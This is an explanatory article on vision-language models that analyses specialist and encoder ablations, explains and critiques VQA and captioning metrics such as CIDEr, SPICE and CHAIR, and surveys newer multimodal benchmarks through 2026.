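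The text detector was the most useful single specialist for reading text in images, but only narrowly. Prismer scored 28.4% on Text-VQA with the text detector alone and 28.2% with the edge detector alone, a difference of about ten questions in 5,000. An edge map at least shows the outlines of letters. A depth map shows almost nothing of a word printed on a flat label, yet depth alone produced 4.8 of the 6.2 points gained with all six specialists. On the spatial test, the text detector alone gave about half of the full gain, though it offers little help with questions such as whether a cat is behind a sofa.

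The gains also aren't additive. On Text-VQA, the six individual gains sum to 32.6 points, more than five times the gain from using all six at once. Some overlap is natural, since object detection and segmentation both name things, but it is much harder to see what depth and text detection have in common.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the small model on 3 million pairs and included specialists that produced only random noise. Accuracy on VQAv2 did not fall, and in some cases it was clearly higher than for a model trained on photographs alone. They suggest that the noise acts as a regulariser, making the training data harder to memorise. They present this as a strength because a useless specialist does no harm, but it also means that a specialist can raise the score without giving the model any information about the picture.

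The design experiments support the same conclusion. Replacing the learned resampler with a random sample of the specialists' features lowered VQAv2 accuracy by only about half a point. Using more tokens for the specialists' features also reduced accuracy, from 72.8% at 64 tokens to 68.1% at 256.

There is some evidence, however, that the content of at least one specialist mattered on VQAv2. When Liu and colleagues replaced part of the depth map with noise, accuracy improved as the share of real depth labels went up. The paper doesn't report the same check on the two narrower tests. A Prismer trained with six noise specialists might score 23% or 28% on Text-VQA, and the claim about specialist knowledge depends heavily on that score.

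The results so far support the claim that adding specialists helps somewhat, but not that the text detector gives Prismer its ability to read or that depth information gives it its spatial understanding. Prismer's results are also poor for someone who wants a model to read labels. With all six specialists, it scored 28.8% on Text-VQA, while Flamingo scored 35.0% without a text detector.

### Limits that Liu and colleagues report

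Unlike Kosmos-1 and Flamingo, Prismer can't learn from solved examples in a prompt. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its small language model. A user with an unusual task would have to fine-tune Prismer.

The specialists were also hard to replace. When Liu and colleagues swapped the segmentation model for one trained on a different dataset, performance dropped notably, even though CLIP still encoded the labels. This weakens an obvious advantage of building from parts, that a better depth or text model could simply replace the old one.

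Leaving out some of the specialists after training also caused a notable drop in performance. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding some of the inputs during training, but the fine-tuned results got worse. The drop seems inconsistent with the table above, where a single specialist does nearly as well as six. Most likely, they trained a separate model for each row, though the paper doesn't make this clear. If so, small differences between the rows could come from variation between training runs.

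### Models with several vision encoders

Later researchers still combined vision models, but they mostly replaced the finished labels with internal vectors from several general vision encoders. These vectors contain more information than a label does. *Eagle* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explored this approach at NVIDIA, and its largest models have five encoders. One of Prismer's co-authors was on the team.

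Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, tested whether such models need all their encoders. They replaced an encoder's output with zeros and measured the relative loss:

$$u = \frac{\text{accuracy with all encoders} - \text{accuracy without this one}}{\text{accuracy with all encoders}}$$

If accuracy falls from 60% to 45%, for example, *u* is 25%. A negative value means that the model does better without the encoder.

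One Eagle model with five encoders lost less than 4% of its performance when Wang and colleagues switched off a well-chosen set of three. Cambrian-1 8B, which has four encoders, performed 3.5% better with one of them switched off. On tasks that require close visual inspection, one of Cambrian-1 8B's encoders had a *u* of −16%.

The exception was questions about text and charts, where a single encoder in another Eagle model had a *u* of 93%, so the model could do almost nothing without it. That is much stronger specialisation than anything in Prismer's results. Large values of *u* need some caution, because a model that has never been run with a blank encoder may fail partly because the input is unfamiliar. Small values are more convincing, since the model still performed well despite the disruption. Wang and colleagues also trained a two-encoder version of Eagle from the start. It kept roughly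 95% of the five-encoder model's performance and took about a third less time to train.

Another way to avoid running several encoders is to train one to imitate the others, a method called distillation. *RADIO1D* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a single student network learns to reproduce all the teachers' vectors for the same image. The student has a small extra module for each teacher because each teacher has its own vector format. *SigLino* (2025) uses such an encoder as the starting point for a multimodal language model.

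Adding more teachers doesn't always improve the encoder either. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) reports that adding SAM3, a segmentation model, to two general-purpose teachers brought no improvement on the benchmarks its developers chose. They kept SAM3 as a teacher because the student could then replace SAM3's own encoder.

### Getting a model to use its specialists

The closest successors to Prismer's depth expert are geometry models, which estimate the three-dimensional layout of a scene from ordinary images. Several groups have fed the output of these models into multimodal language models to improve spatial reasoning. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning*, found that simply merging geometry tokens with image tokens and fine-tuning often helped little. The geometry brought only marginal gains on static scenes, and a model could do better without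 it on questions about moving scenes.

They argue that the model never learns to use the geometry because it can answer many training questions from the look of the image alone. They therefore hide some of the ordinary visual tokens during training, which leaves the geometry as the best remaining source of information. Liu and colleagues had also tried hiding inputs, but they did it so that Prismer could cope with missing specialists.

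Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoReader*, ran the kind of check that Prismer lacked. They first trained a small module to turn camera positions and depth into tokens that a frozen language model could use to write a description, such as how many metres the observer moved to the right. They then fine-tuned the language model to answer questions with those tokens. On MindCube-Tiny, a test of 1,050 questions about scenes photographed from several viewpoints, a small Qwen model scored 89.2% after both stages and 54.7% without the first.

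They then altered the geometry. Removing its content cut accuracy from 89.2% to 77.2%, and assigning the camera positions to the wrong views cut it to 63.1%. Wrong geometry lowered accuracy more than missing geometry did, which is good evidence that the model was relying on it. Blanking the geometry-trained vectors in a version of 3DThinker, an earlier model, hardly changed its accuracy.

These tests used camera positions from the dataset's annotations, which are more accurate than a specialist's estimates. With estimated geometry, the method still reached 94.3% on a larger Qwen model. On other spatial benchmarks, adding geometry to the same fine-tuning mainly improved results on questions about distances and camera movement, while results on other questions stayed about the same. One would expect this pattern if a specialist adds knowledge of its own.

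### Vision models as tools

Prismer runs all six specialists on every photograph, including the text detector when there is no text. A model that calls tools runs only the specialists it selects for a question. Liu and colleagues objected to existing systems in which a language model wrote a short program to call vision models, because a specialist's mistake early in the program would carry through to the answer. They saw Prismer's joint training as a way to avoid this.

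Tool use has nonetheless become a major line of work. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) lists systems that call specialist models while reasoning. These models handle depth, edges, object detection and reading text, a set close to Prismer's original one. One of the systems, ReVPT, from *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools* (2025), learns to choose its tools through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results.

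When training of this kind raises a score, the tool may not be the reason. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to crop and enlarge parts of an image, and tested them with and without the tool at 21 points during training. By their measure, more than 70% of the improvement appeared in the tests without the tool. They also trained the same two models without the tool. Tested without it, these versions scored 64.4% and 67.8%, almost the same as the versions trained with the tool, which scored 63.6% and 68.1%.

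The training mostly taught the models to avoid mistakes that the tool caused. It helped much less with questions they couldn't answer without the tool. Ma and colleagues examined 99 cases in which one model called the tool and still got such a question wrong. In 52 it cropped the wrong area, and in 37 it had the right area in view but gave the wrong answer. Cropping is a modest test of the idea, because an enlarged image doesn't add outside expertise the way a depth or text model would.

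Some recent work uses the specialists only during training. GeoVR, described in *GT-VLM* (2026), learns from a geometry model and then runs without it. In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) start with a model that calls visual tools and gradually withdraw them, while rewarding the model both for correct answers and for predicting what each tool would have shown. They report that the finished model, which uses no tools, is faster than models that still call them and scores higher on a range of visual benchmarks.

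## How captions and answers are scored

Prismer scores far higher than Kosmos-1, with 78.4 against 51.0 on VQAv2 and 129.7 against 84.7 on COCO captions. To judge how much of that lead is real, readers need to know what the scores measure.

### VQA accuracy

People often give different answers to the same question about a picture, so Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers to each one. If *n* of the annotators gave the same answer as the model, the basic score is

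$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\, 1\right)$$

An answer gets full marks if it matches the answers of at least three annotators. Before comparing answers, the scoring program puts them in lower case, converts number words to digits, and removes punctuation and articles.

There is one refinement. A human annotator's answer can only be compared with the other nine, so to keep human and machine scores comparable, the program also scores the model against nine annotators at a time. It leaves out each annotator in turn and averages the ten results, a procedure that *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) writes out as a formula. In terms of *n*, it comes to

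$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{n}{10}\min\left(\frac{n-1}{3}, 1\right) + \frac{10-n}{10}\min\left(\frac{n}{3}, 1\right)$$

Suppose ten people answer "How many slices of pizza are there?" Five say "8", three say "6", one says "7" and one says "lots". If the model's answer is "6", leaving out one of the three people who gave that answer yields a score of 2/3, and leaving out any of the other seven yields 1. The average is (3 × 2/3 + 7 × 1) / 10, or 90%.

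| Model's answer | Matching annotators | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight | 5 | 100% |
| 6 | 3 | 90% |
| 7 | 1 | 30% |
| Eight slices | 0 | 0% |

The answers "six" and "eight" both score at least 90%, though the pizza can't have both six and eight slices. "Eight slices" scores zero, even though it means the same as "eight". An assistant that answers in full sentences would score close to zero unless its prompt asked for an answer of one or two words.

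The formula is particularly lenient on yes/no questions. If six annotators say "yes" and four say "no", either answer gets full marks. This is probably one reason a program that always answered "yes" scored 70.8% on the yes/no questions in the original dataset, although only 58.8% of the annotators' yes/no answers were "yes".

Requiring exact wording lowers even people's scores considerably on questions that call for neither yes/no nor a number. Human annotators scored only 73% on these, compared with about 96% on yes/no questions. Some of the gap reflects real disagreement, and some arises because one person writes "happy" and another writes "joyful". Agrawal and colleagues considered measures that give credit for similar words, but rejected them because they also tend to treat "left" and "right" as similar.

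### CIDEr

A caption is too long for exact matching, so caption metrics usually measure partial overlap with captions that people wrote. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, proposed the one that Kosmos-1's and Prismer's developers both report. It works in four steps:

1. Split each caption into all its sequences of one, two, three and four words.
2. Give each sequence a weight that is higher the more often it occurs in the caption and the rarer it is across the whole dataset.
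3. For each sequence length, treat the weights as a vector and compute the cosine similarity between the model's caption and each human one. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common.
4. Average over the human captions and over the four lengths.

The weight of sequence *k* is

$$g_k = \frac{h_k}{\sum_l h_l} \, \log \frac{N}{N_k}$$

where $h_k$ is how often the sequence occurs in the caption, *N* is the number of images, and $N_k$ is the number of images with at least one human caption that contains it. A word that appears in the captions of every image gets a weight of zero.

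Take a single human caption, "a sliced pizza on a wooden table", and a model that writes "a sliced pizza on a wooden floor". Suppose there are 10,000 images. The word "a" appears in the captions for all of them, "on" for 5,000, "wooden", "table" and "floor" for 1,000 each, and "sliced" and "pizza" for 100 each. With logarithms to base 10 (the base doesn't affect the result), the rarity weights are 0 for "a", 0.3 for "on", 1 for "wooden", "table" and "floor", and 2 for "sliced" and "pizza". The captions are equally long, so the division by length cancels out, and the similarity for single words is

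$$\frac{2^2 + 2^2 + 0.3^2 + 1^2}{2^2 + 2^2 + 0.3^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} = \frac{9.09}{10.09} \approx 0.90$$

If we assume for simplicity that all longer sequences are equally rare, the similarity between the captions is 0.83 for word pairs (five of six shared), 0.80 for triples (four of five) and 0.75 for sequences of four words (three of four). The average of the four similarities is 0.82, a very high score for a caption that wrongly puts the pizza on the floor.

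Now suppose the model writes "eight slices of margherita ready to eat", and this is true. It shares no words with the human caption, so it scores zero. The original CIDEr reduces words to their stems and would have matched "slices" with "sliced", but the version used for COCO doesn't use stemming. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) points out that overlap between word sequences is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to judge a caption good.

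Using several human captions helps, but people describe the same photograph in very different ways. For one picture of a cow, Vedantam and colleagues' annotators wrote both "A cow is standing in a field" and "This horned creature is getting his picture taken". The second caption is true but would score badly against the first.

The COCO version, called CIDEr-D, also limits the credit for repeated words, penalises captions whose length differs from that of the human ones, and multiplies the result by 10. Papers usually multiply it by another 100, so the scale runs to 1,000, and Kosmos-1's 84.7 corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.085. Human captions score about as low. *Microsoft COCO Captions* scored one person's caption for each image against five other people's, and the result was equivalent to 85.4.

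Prismer's 129.7 is far above that, but this doesn't mean that it describes pictures better than people do. Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr to measure how closely a caption matches what most people would write, and warned that this is often not the caption people like best. They collected their human judgments by showing workers three sentences, without the image, and asking which of two was more like the third. A model can do very well on such a measure by learning the most typical wording, while any one person's caption has quirks.

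The typical wording of COCO captions also reflects its annotators' instructions. They had to write at least eight words and leave out unimportant details, people's names and guesses about what might happen next. Someone who can't see a tin probably wants to know what the small print on its label says, which a COCO annotator could easily have considered unimportant.

### Objects, relations and inventions

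Anderson and colleagues designed SPICE to compare what captions claim about the picture instead of how they are worded. A parser converts each caption into a scene graph, a list of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. "A sliced pizza on a wooden table" yields five facts:

- there is a pizza
- there is a table
- the pizza is sliced
- the table is wooden
- the pizza is on the table

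SPICE then combines precision *P*, the share of the model's facts that match the human captions, with recall *R*, the share of the human facts that the model mentions. *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022) gives the formula as

$$\text{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The caption with the wooden floor also yields five facts, but only two match: that there is a pizza and that it is sliced. Precision and recall are both 2/5, so SPICE is 0.40, compared with 0.82 for CIDEr. The lower score is more sensible, although the margherita caption still scores little or nothing. SPICE also ignores grammar, and *Visual Relationship Detection using Scene Graphs* (2020) notes that a model could exploit this by listing objects and attributes without forming a proper sentence.

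CLIPScore, which Hessel and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no human captions. It uses CLIP to turn the image and the caption into vectors *v* and *c* and computes

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

This allows the margherita caption to score well, because CLIP's training data probably included many pizzas labelled that way. But the score is only as good as CLIP's ability to match captions to images, and a single similarity between two vectors can easily fail to reflect one wrong detail.

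None of these metrics reports hallucinations separately. CHAIR, from Rohrbach and colleagues' *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* of 2018, does so for objects. It looks for mentions of COCO's 80 object categories and checks them against the objects known to be in the image:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

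If a caption mentions a pizza, a table, a fork and a knife, and the picture has no cutlery, $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 2/4, or 50%. Lower scores are better. Rohrbach and colleagues found that a standard metric combined with CHAIR agreed more closely with human ratings than the standard metric alone.

CHAIR doesn't count invented colours, numbers or actions, and the caption with the pizza on the floor gets a perfect score because "floor" is not one of the 80 categories. The caption "a pizza" also gets a perfect score, although it leaves out everything else in the image. POPE, a later test, consists of direct questions to the model about whether particular objects are present.

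### Judges and checklists

Current models can write a paragraph about a picture, and a metric based on short captions can't assess much of that paragraph. One alternative is to use another multimodal language model as the judge. It receives the image and two captions, sometimes with a human description, and chooses the better caption or rates them as tied.

A checklist makes the judge's task more specific. VDC-Score, originally a metric for video captions, turns a human description into questions with known answers and has a language model check whether the caption gives those answers. For the pizza, the questions might be what the food is, whether it is sliced, what surface it is on and what that surface is made of. The margherita caption would get credit for the first two. HAERAE-Vision, a benchmark of real users' questions, also uses checklists.

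However, a checklist based on a human description can detect omissions, but it has no question about a fork that the description didn't mention, so a caption that invents one loses no marks. The margherita caption and the one with the floor might also get similar marks, though the first only leaves out the table and the second gets it wrong.

### How well the metrics agree with people

Anderson and colleagues measured how well metrics agreed with human judgments of captioning systems on COCO. The correlation was 0.88 for SPICE, 0.53 for METEOR and 0.43 for CIDEr. METEOR matches individual words, including synonyms and related forms. These correlations compare whole systems, so they don't show how often a metric picks the better of two captions.

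Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, tested both kinds of agreement on long captions. They first had annotators score captions from 1 to 5, but the annotators were too inconsistent, so they switched to comparing pairs. Graduate students saw an image with two anonymous descriptions and chose the better one, or a tie, based on precision and coverage of the important content. They were told to penalize hallucinations strictly. They made 6,522 judgments, averaging 142 seconds each, on descriptions by 14 models and by people.

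The table shows how often each metric's verdict matched the annotator's, and how closely its ranking of the models matched the human ranking (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order).

| Metric | Same verdict on a pair | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Another human annotator | 68.3% | – |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with a human description | 62.7% | 0.94 |
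| Choosing the longer caption | 58.5% | 0.71 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.79 |
| VDC-Score | 55.7% | 0.89 |
| SPICE | 41.7% | 0.28 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | −0.28 |
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.57 |

Choosing the longer caption beat every metric designed for short captions except METEOR, and it beat METEOR too on individual pairs of captions. Cheng and colleagues set the metrics to produce ties about as often as people did. Under that rule, random guessing would agree with people at least a third of the time, so CLIPScore did no better than chance on individual pairs.

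With only about 14 models, a rank correlation must be above roughly 0.54 or below roughly −0.54 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. CIDEr's ranking was therefore essentially unrelated to the human one, while CLIPScore's does seem to have been partly reversed. CLIP's text encoder reads at most 77 tokens, which is a handicap with long captions, but a version adapted for longer text also did badly, with 40.0% agreement and a correlation of −0.23.

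SPICE's fall from 0.88 to 0.28 is a good reason not to assume that a metric that works for one kind of caption will work for another. CIDEr was also at a disadvantage here, because it compares a caption with the consensus among human captions, and a single long description provides no consensus. Its designers thought even five human captions per image were too few and collected 50.

The language-model judge did best by a clear margin. Its agreement with the human ranking doesn't depend on using GPT-4o as the judge. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL, used as judges, produced rankings that correlated with the human one at 0.92 and 0.91. This check matters because GPT-4o was also among the models being ranked and came out near the top, so it could have favoured its own captions. Cheng and colleagues also measured how far each metric over- or underestimated each model's win rate. The average error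 was 4.4 points for GPT-4o and 8.2 for METEOR.

A judge can rank models well even if it is often wrong about individual captions, because random mistakes average out over thousands of pairs. On pairs of captions from closely matched models, GPT-4o agreed with people only 56% of the time, compared with 62% for a second annotator. That level of agreement is good enough for a leaderboard but not for checking one important caption. Cheng and colleagues built an automatic leaderboard that costs about $4 per model.

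Human voters rated GPT-4o's descriptions as good as or better than those written by people, partly because the human writers sometimes overlooked details. Most open models did clearly worse. However, the voters were sighted students of language processing who could see the image as they read.

### When the reader can't see the image

People who rely on a description have different needs, which depend on why the image is there. A photograph of a pizza could illustrate an article about Naples, wood-fired ovens or food photography, and each would call for a different description. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss et al., 2022), blind and low-vision participants rated descriptions of images from Wikipedia articles and valued those that took the article into account.

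CLIPScore can't measure this because it compares only the image and the caption, so a given description gets the same score in every article. Kreiss and colleagues found that metrics of this kind did not match the participants' ratings. A version of CLIPScore that also used the context came closer, though they presented it only as a proof of concept. CIDEr has much the same problem on COCO, because COCO's annotators described photographs without a surrounding article or purpose.

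### When annotators disagree

Every metric that uses human answers or captions needs a rule for when people disagree. VQA accuracy keeps disputed questions and gives credit to several answers. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026) instead takes a majority vote for street scenes and drops the ties.

Twelve people from seven community organisations in Montreal described 100 scenes, half of them photographs and half synthetic images. They filled in a form covering 30 dimensions, from seating and vegetation to the overall impression, and seven multimodal models then filled in the same form. On questions with a single answer, a model scored a point for matching the majority. On questions where several labels could apply, the target was every label that at least half the annotators had chosen. The score was the Jaccard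 index, which is the number of labels in both the target and the model's answer divided by the number in either. If the target was benches and chairs and the model chose benches and picnic tables, the score would be 1/3.

The twelve participants completed 230 forms, an average of 2.3 per scene, and some scenes had only one. If a scene has one annotator, that person's opinion counts as the majority. If two annotators disagree on a single-answer question, the scene doesn't count toward the score for that question. If they disagree on a question with several labels, every label that either of them chose counts as agreed, because one of two annotators is enough to meet the threshold of half. This makes the question easier to get partly right.

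Models generally scored higher on dimensions where people agreed more. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025), an earlier paper on the same data, reports that human agreement was highest on how many people were present, on seating and on economic activities such as shops and cafés. Economic activities were an exception, since the models did only moderately well on them despite the high human agreement. This points to a fault in the models or the prompt. Where people disagree, a low score may be weak evidence about the model.

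Some of the disagreement came from the annotation form. For the overall impression, annotators had to choose one label from a list that included "inviting", "comfortable" and "accessible". A square can be all three, so two people with the same opinion could give different answers.

Abstentions caused a similar problem. Annotators could choose "cannot judge" or "not applicable" for the overall impression, but models were instructed to use "not applicable" whenever the evidence was unclear. Several models then chose it more often than people did. Scoring "not applicable" as an ordinary label counts two abstentions as agreement, which can inflate the result. Mushkani excluded abstentions from the main scores and argues that benchmarks should report them, along with human agreement, beside the models' results.

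The overall scores, from 0.16 to 0.31, need some caution. The best model, Claude Sonnet, averaged 0.31 on all dimensions and 0.48 on those that allow several labels. About two-thirds of the dimensions allow several labels, so with equal weighting, 0.48 on those alone would give an overall average of about 0.32, even if the model scored zero on the rest. The two averages must therefore handle missing items differently, and the pattern across dimensions is more informative than either average.

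### Comparing Kosmos-1 and Prismer

The two models' scores come from the same metrics, and for VQAv2 even from the same portion of the test. Almost everything else about the tests was different:

| | Kosmos-1 | Prismer |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 accuracy | 51.0% | 78.4% |
| Training on VQAv2 questions | None | Ten passes, plus questions from another dataset |
| Form of the answer | Written freely | Chosen from a fixed list |
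| Image size for VQAv2 | 224 by 224 | 480 by 480 |
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 84.7 | 129.7 |
| COCO captions in training | No | Yes |

Fine-tuning and sharper images could together account for most of the 27.4-point gap on VQAv2, since they raised Flamingo's score by almost as much. Fine-tuning teaches a model what the pictures and questions are like, and also what form the answers should take, such as "8" rather than "eight slices".

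The fixed list also kept Prismer from losing marks for unusual phrasing, because Liu and colleagues had it compute the probability of each answer on the list and took the most probable one. Huang and colleagues instead let Kosmos-1 write until it produced an end marker. A list needn't be very long to be useful, since the 1,000 most common answers covered 83% of those in the original VQA dataset. A fixed list probably helps much less on VQAv2 than it did for Kosmos-1 on ImageNet, because VQAv2 answers are short and common, but neither group measured its effect on VQAv2.

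Both caption results are labelled "zero-shot", although Prismer's main training included COCO. Further fine-tuning on COCO added only 6.8 points, which suggests that Prismer had already learned most of what it could from that dataset. Kosmos-1 gained 17 points from just four example captions in its prompt. Four captions can hardly have taught it to recognise more objects, so most of that gain probably came from copying their style.

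Subtracting these effects would not give a fair score, because they come from different models and may overlap. Prismer may well be the better captioner. It scored 107.9 on NoCaps without training on that dataset, but Huang and colleagues didn't test Kosmos-1 there, and Liu and colleagues report no result on Flickr30k. COCO is therefore the only caption test the two papers share, and Prismer was trained on it.

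## What current models achieve on standard benchmarks

Announcements of new models now rarely include scores on VQAv2 or COCO captions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, lists dozens of scores but none for either test. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, also omits both. Researchers such as Gu and colleagues still use VQAv2 to check whether a more efficient design loses accuracy.

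### Why the older tests fell out of use

On COCO, models such as Prismer overtook people on CIDEr without becoming better at describing pictures, mostly by learning the annotators' typical wording.

VQAv2 scores had begun to rank weaker models above stronger ones. When Google announced its first Gemini models in December 2023, it reported zero-shot scores of 77.8% for Gemini Ultra and 77.2% for GPT-4V. After fine-tuning, Flamingo had scored 82.0% and Prismer 78.4%, though Prismer was not better than GPT-4V in any way that would matter to a user.

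Models also had little room left to improve, since even people had scored only about 83% on the original VQA dataset. A benchmark is saturated when the best models are so close to the highest attainable score that the remaining differences are a poor measure of ability. That highest score is below 100% whenever annotators disagree or the answer key contains mistakes.

COCO and VQAv2 also became ordinary training data. LLaVA was trained on conversations about COCO photographs, and the next version added VQAv2 to its training data.

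### Expert questions with figures

The best-known replacement is MMMU, which Yue and colleagues published in November 2023. More than 50 university students collected about 11,500 questions from textbooks, exams and online sources. The questions cover 30 subjects, from art history to electrical engineering, and nearly all are multiple-choice. A question might show a circuit diagram and ask for the voltage across a resistor, or show a medical scan and ask for the diagnosis. GPT-4V scored 56%. Final-year students, who could consult their textbooks, scored between 76% and 89%.

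Text-only models could answer many of the questions without the pictures, so in 2024 the team built a harder version, MMMU-Pro, in three steps:

1. They gave the questions, without images, to four text-only models, ten times each. They dropped any question that at least three of the four usually got right, and sampled 1,800 of the rest.
2. They raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, which cuts the score for guessing from about 25% to about 10%. Checking the new options removed another 70 questions and left 1,730.
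3. They made a second version of every question as a single screenshot or photograph, so that the model has to read the question and the options from the image as well.

The usual MMMU-Pro score is the average of the ten-option and image-only versions, as in Google (2026). GPT-4o scored 69% on MMMU but 52% on MMMU-Pro. The first step in building MMMU-Pro removed only the questions that text models of 2024 could guess, so stronger models can probably still answer some of the remaining questions without the image.

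By November 2025, Gemini 3 had reached 81% on MMMU-Pro, as Fortune (2025) reported, and this test is now becoming less useful too. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can download, scores 76.9% according to Google, about four points below Gemini 3. With 1,730 questions, the 95% margin for a score near 80% is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1730}} \approx 0.019$$

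or about 1.9 points either way, so the test can't reliably separate models that are a point or two apart. The launch tables for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both leave it out.

An MMMU-Pro score depends on both visual perception and subject knowledge. A model can fail a question about a scan because it overlooks a shadow or because it doesn't know what the shadow means. Gemma 4's other results vary a lot by subject. It scores 85.6% on MATH-Vision, which uses competition math problems with diagrams, and 61.3% on the image questions in MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark.

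### Reading documents

In OmniDocBench, the model receives an image of a page, such as a newspaper, a textbook or handwritten notes, and has to reproduce its contents, including tables and formulas. The score is an edit distance, which is based on the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the correct text:

$$d = \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

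Google reports an average score of 0.131 (zero is perfect) for Gemma 4's 31-billion-parameter version, so roughly an eighth of the output would need correcting. The score probably overstates the number of real mistakes, because there are often several correct ways to write the same formula or table.

Models were far worse at reading in 2023, before the benchmark existed. Kosmos-1 gave the exact answer to fewer than 4% of questions about web pages when it had only screenshots.

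OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on reading sheet music, using string quartet scores. The measure is one minus an edit distance, so 1 is perfect. Astra scored 0.84, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, scored 0.19. Training on this kind of material probably explains part of such a large gain in about two months. Even so, the task is visually demanding, because a note's pitch depends on whether a small oval sits on a line or just above it.

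### Reading charts

CharXiv, a 2024 benchmark, contains about 2,300 charts from scientific papers. Its reasoning questions require the model to combine several parts of a chart, for example to identify which of four curves falls fastest after a certain point. GPT-4o scored 47% that year, compared with about 80% for people. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 88.7% (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Anthropic used a newer test of chart recognition, Chartography, in its November 2026 table. The models had no tools, so they couldn't enlarge part of a chart or measure it with a program.

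| Model | Chartography |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 72.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.8% |

The best models from three companies are within 2.4 points of each other, and all of them get more than a quarter of the test wrong. Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as its most capable model for coding and knowledge work, but it trailed Opus 5.5 by almost 20 points on this test, and its successor scored 28.6 points higher. This suggests that a model's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it reads charts.

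Scores can also depend on how long a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports results on GDP.pdf, which it uses to test visual reasoning. Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at its "high" setting, level with the best results so far, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 28.4%. Artificial Analysis considers this a significant improvement. But at the "xhigh" setting, which uses more effort per question, Neon scored 28.0%, slightly below Carbon. Neon's lead at "high" is therefore weak evidence that it has better visual ability.

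### Reading computer screens

ScreenSpot-Pro, from early 2025, consists of full-size screenshots of professional software, each with a short instruction, such as to select the crop tool. The model answers with a position on the screen and is right if that position falls inside the target. The average target covers only 0.07% of the screenshot, equivalent to a square about 76 pixels wide on a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels. At the 224 by 224 pixels that Kosmos-1 accepts, the target would be about 6 pixels wide, smaller than a single patch.

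The best model at the benchmark's launch scored 18.9%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 72.7%, according to Google's launch table as reproduced by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% in the same table. It could describe a screenshot well, so its low score probably reflects trouble giving exact coordinates more than trouble seeing.

OpenAI's table now lists GPT-6 Astra at 92.7%, Claude Fable 5 at 87.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.9%, all without tools. This is one of the clearest improvements in the field, and the skill tested closely matches something users want. However, finding a button is only one step of a computer task, and Astra scores lower on whole tasks.

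### Video

Video-MMMU, from January 2025, applies the idea of MMMU to lectures. It has 300 university-level videos with three questions each. The first asks about something visible or audible in the lecture, the second tests whether the model understood the explanation, and the third asks it to apply the method to a new problem. GPT-4o scored 61% and people scored 74%. According to Fortune, Gemini 3 scored 87.6% in November 2025.

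That result is a year old, so the best current models may well do better. The launch tables for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 include no video benchmark. Lectures are an easy kind of video in one respect, because the speaker says much of what matters and the slides show it. A high score on them is little evidence that a model can follow a football match or notice a pan left on the stove.

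### Small details, counting and spatial relations

V\*Bench, from December 2023, uses large photographs in which the relevant object is tiny. A question might be about the colour of a distant cyclist's helmet, or whether a dog is left or right of a bin. GPT-4V scored 55%, while people answered almost every question correctly.

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, used V\*Bench and three similar benchmarks to find out which errors disappear as models grow. They tested 26 open models from the QwenVL and InternVL families at various image sizes, more than 536,000 answers in all, and fitted the formula

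$$L(N, R) = e_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{R^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the share of wrong answers, *N* is the size of the language model, *R* is the number of visual tokens, and *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. The second term shrinks as *N* grows, and the third shrinks as *R* grows. The first term, $e_\infty$, is the share of answers that would still be wrong however large *N* and *R* became.

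For reading text and identifying objects, that remaining error was mostly close to zero, so larger models given sharper images should eventually answer nearly all such questions correctly. For reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite photographs, it was 78%, about the same as guessing among four or five options. The skill a question required explained 37% of the variation, while the type of picture explained 8%.

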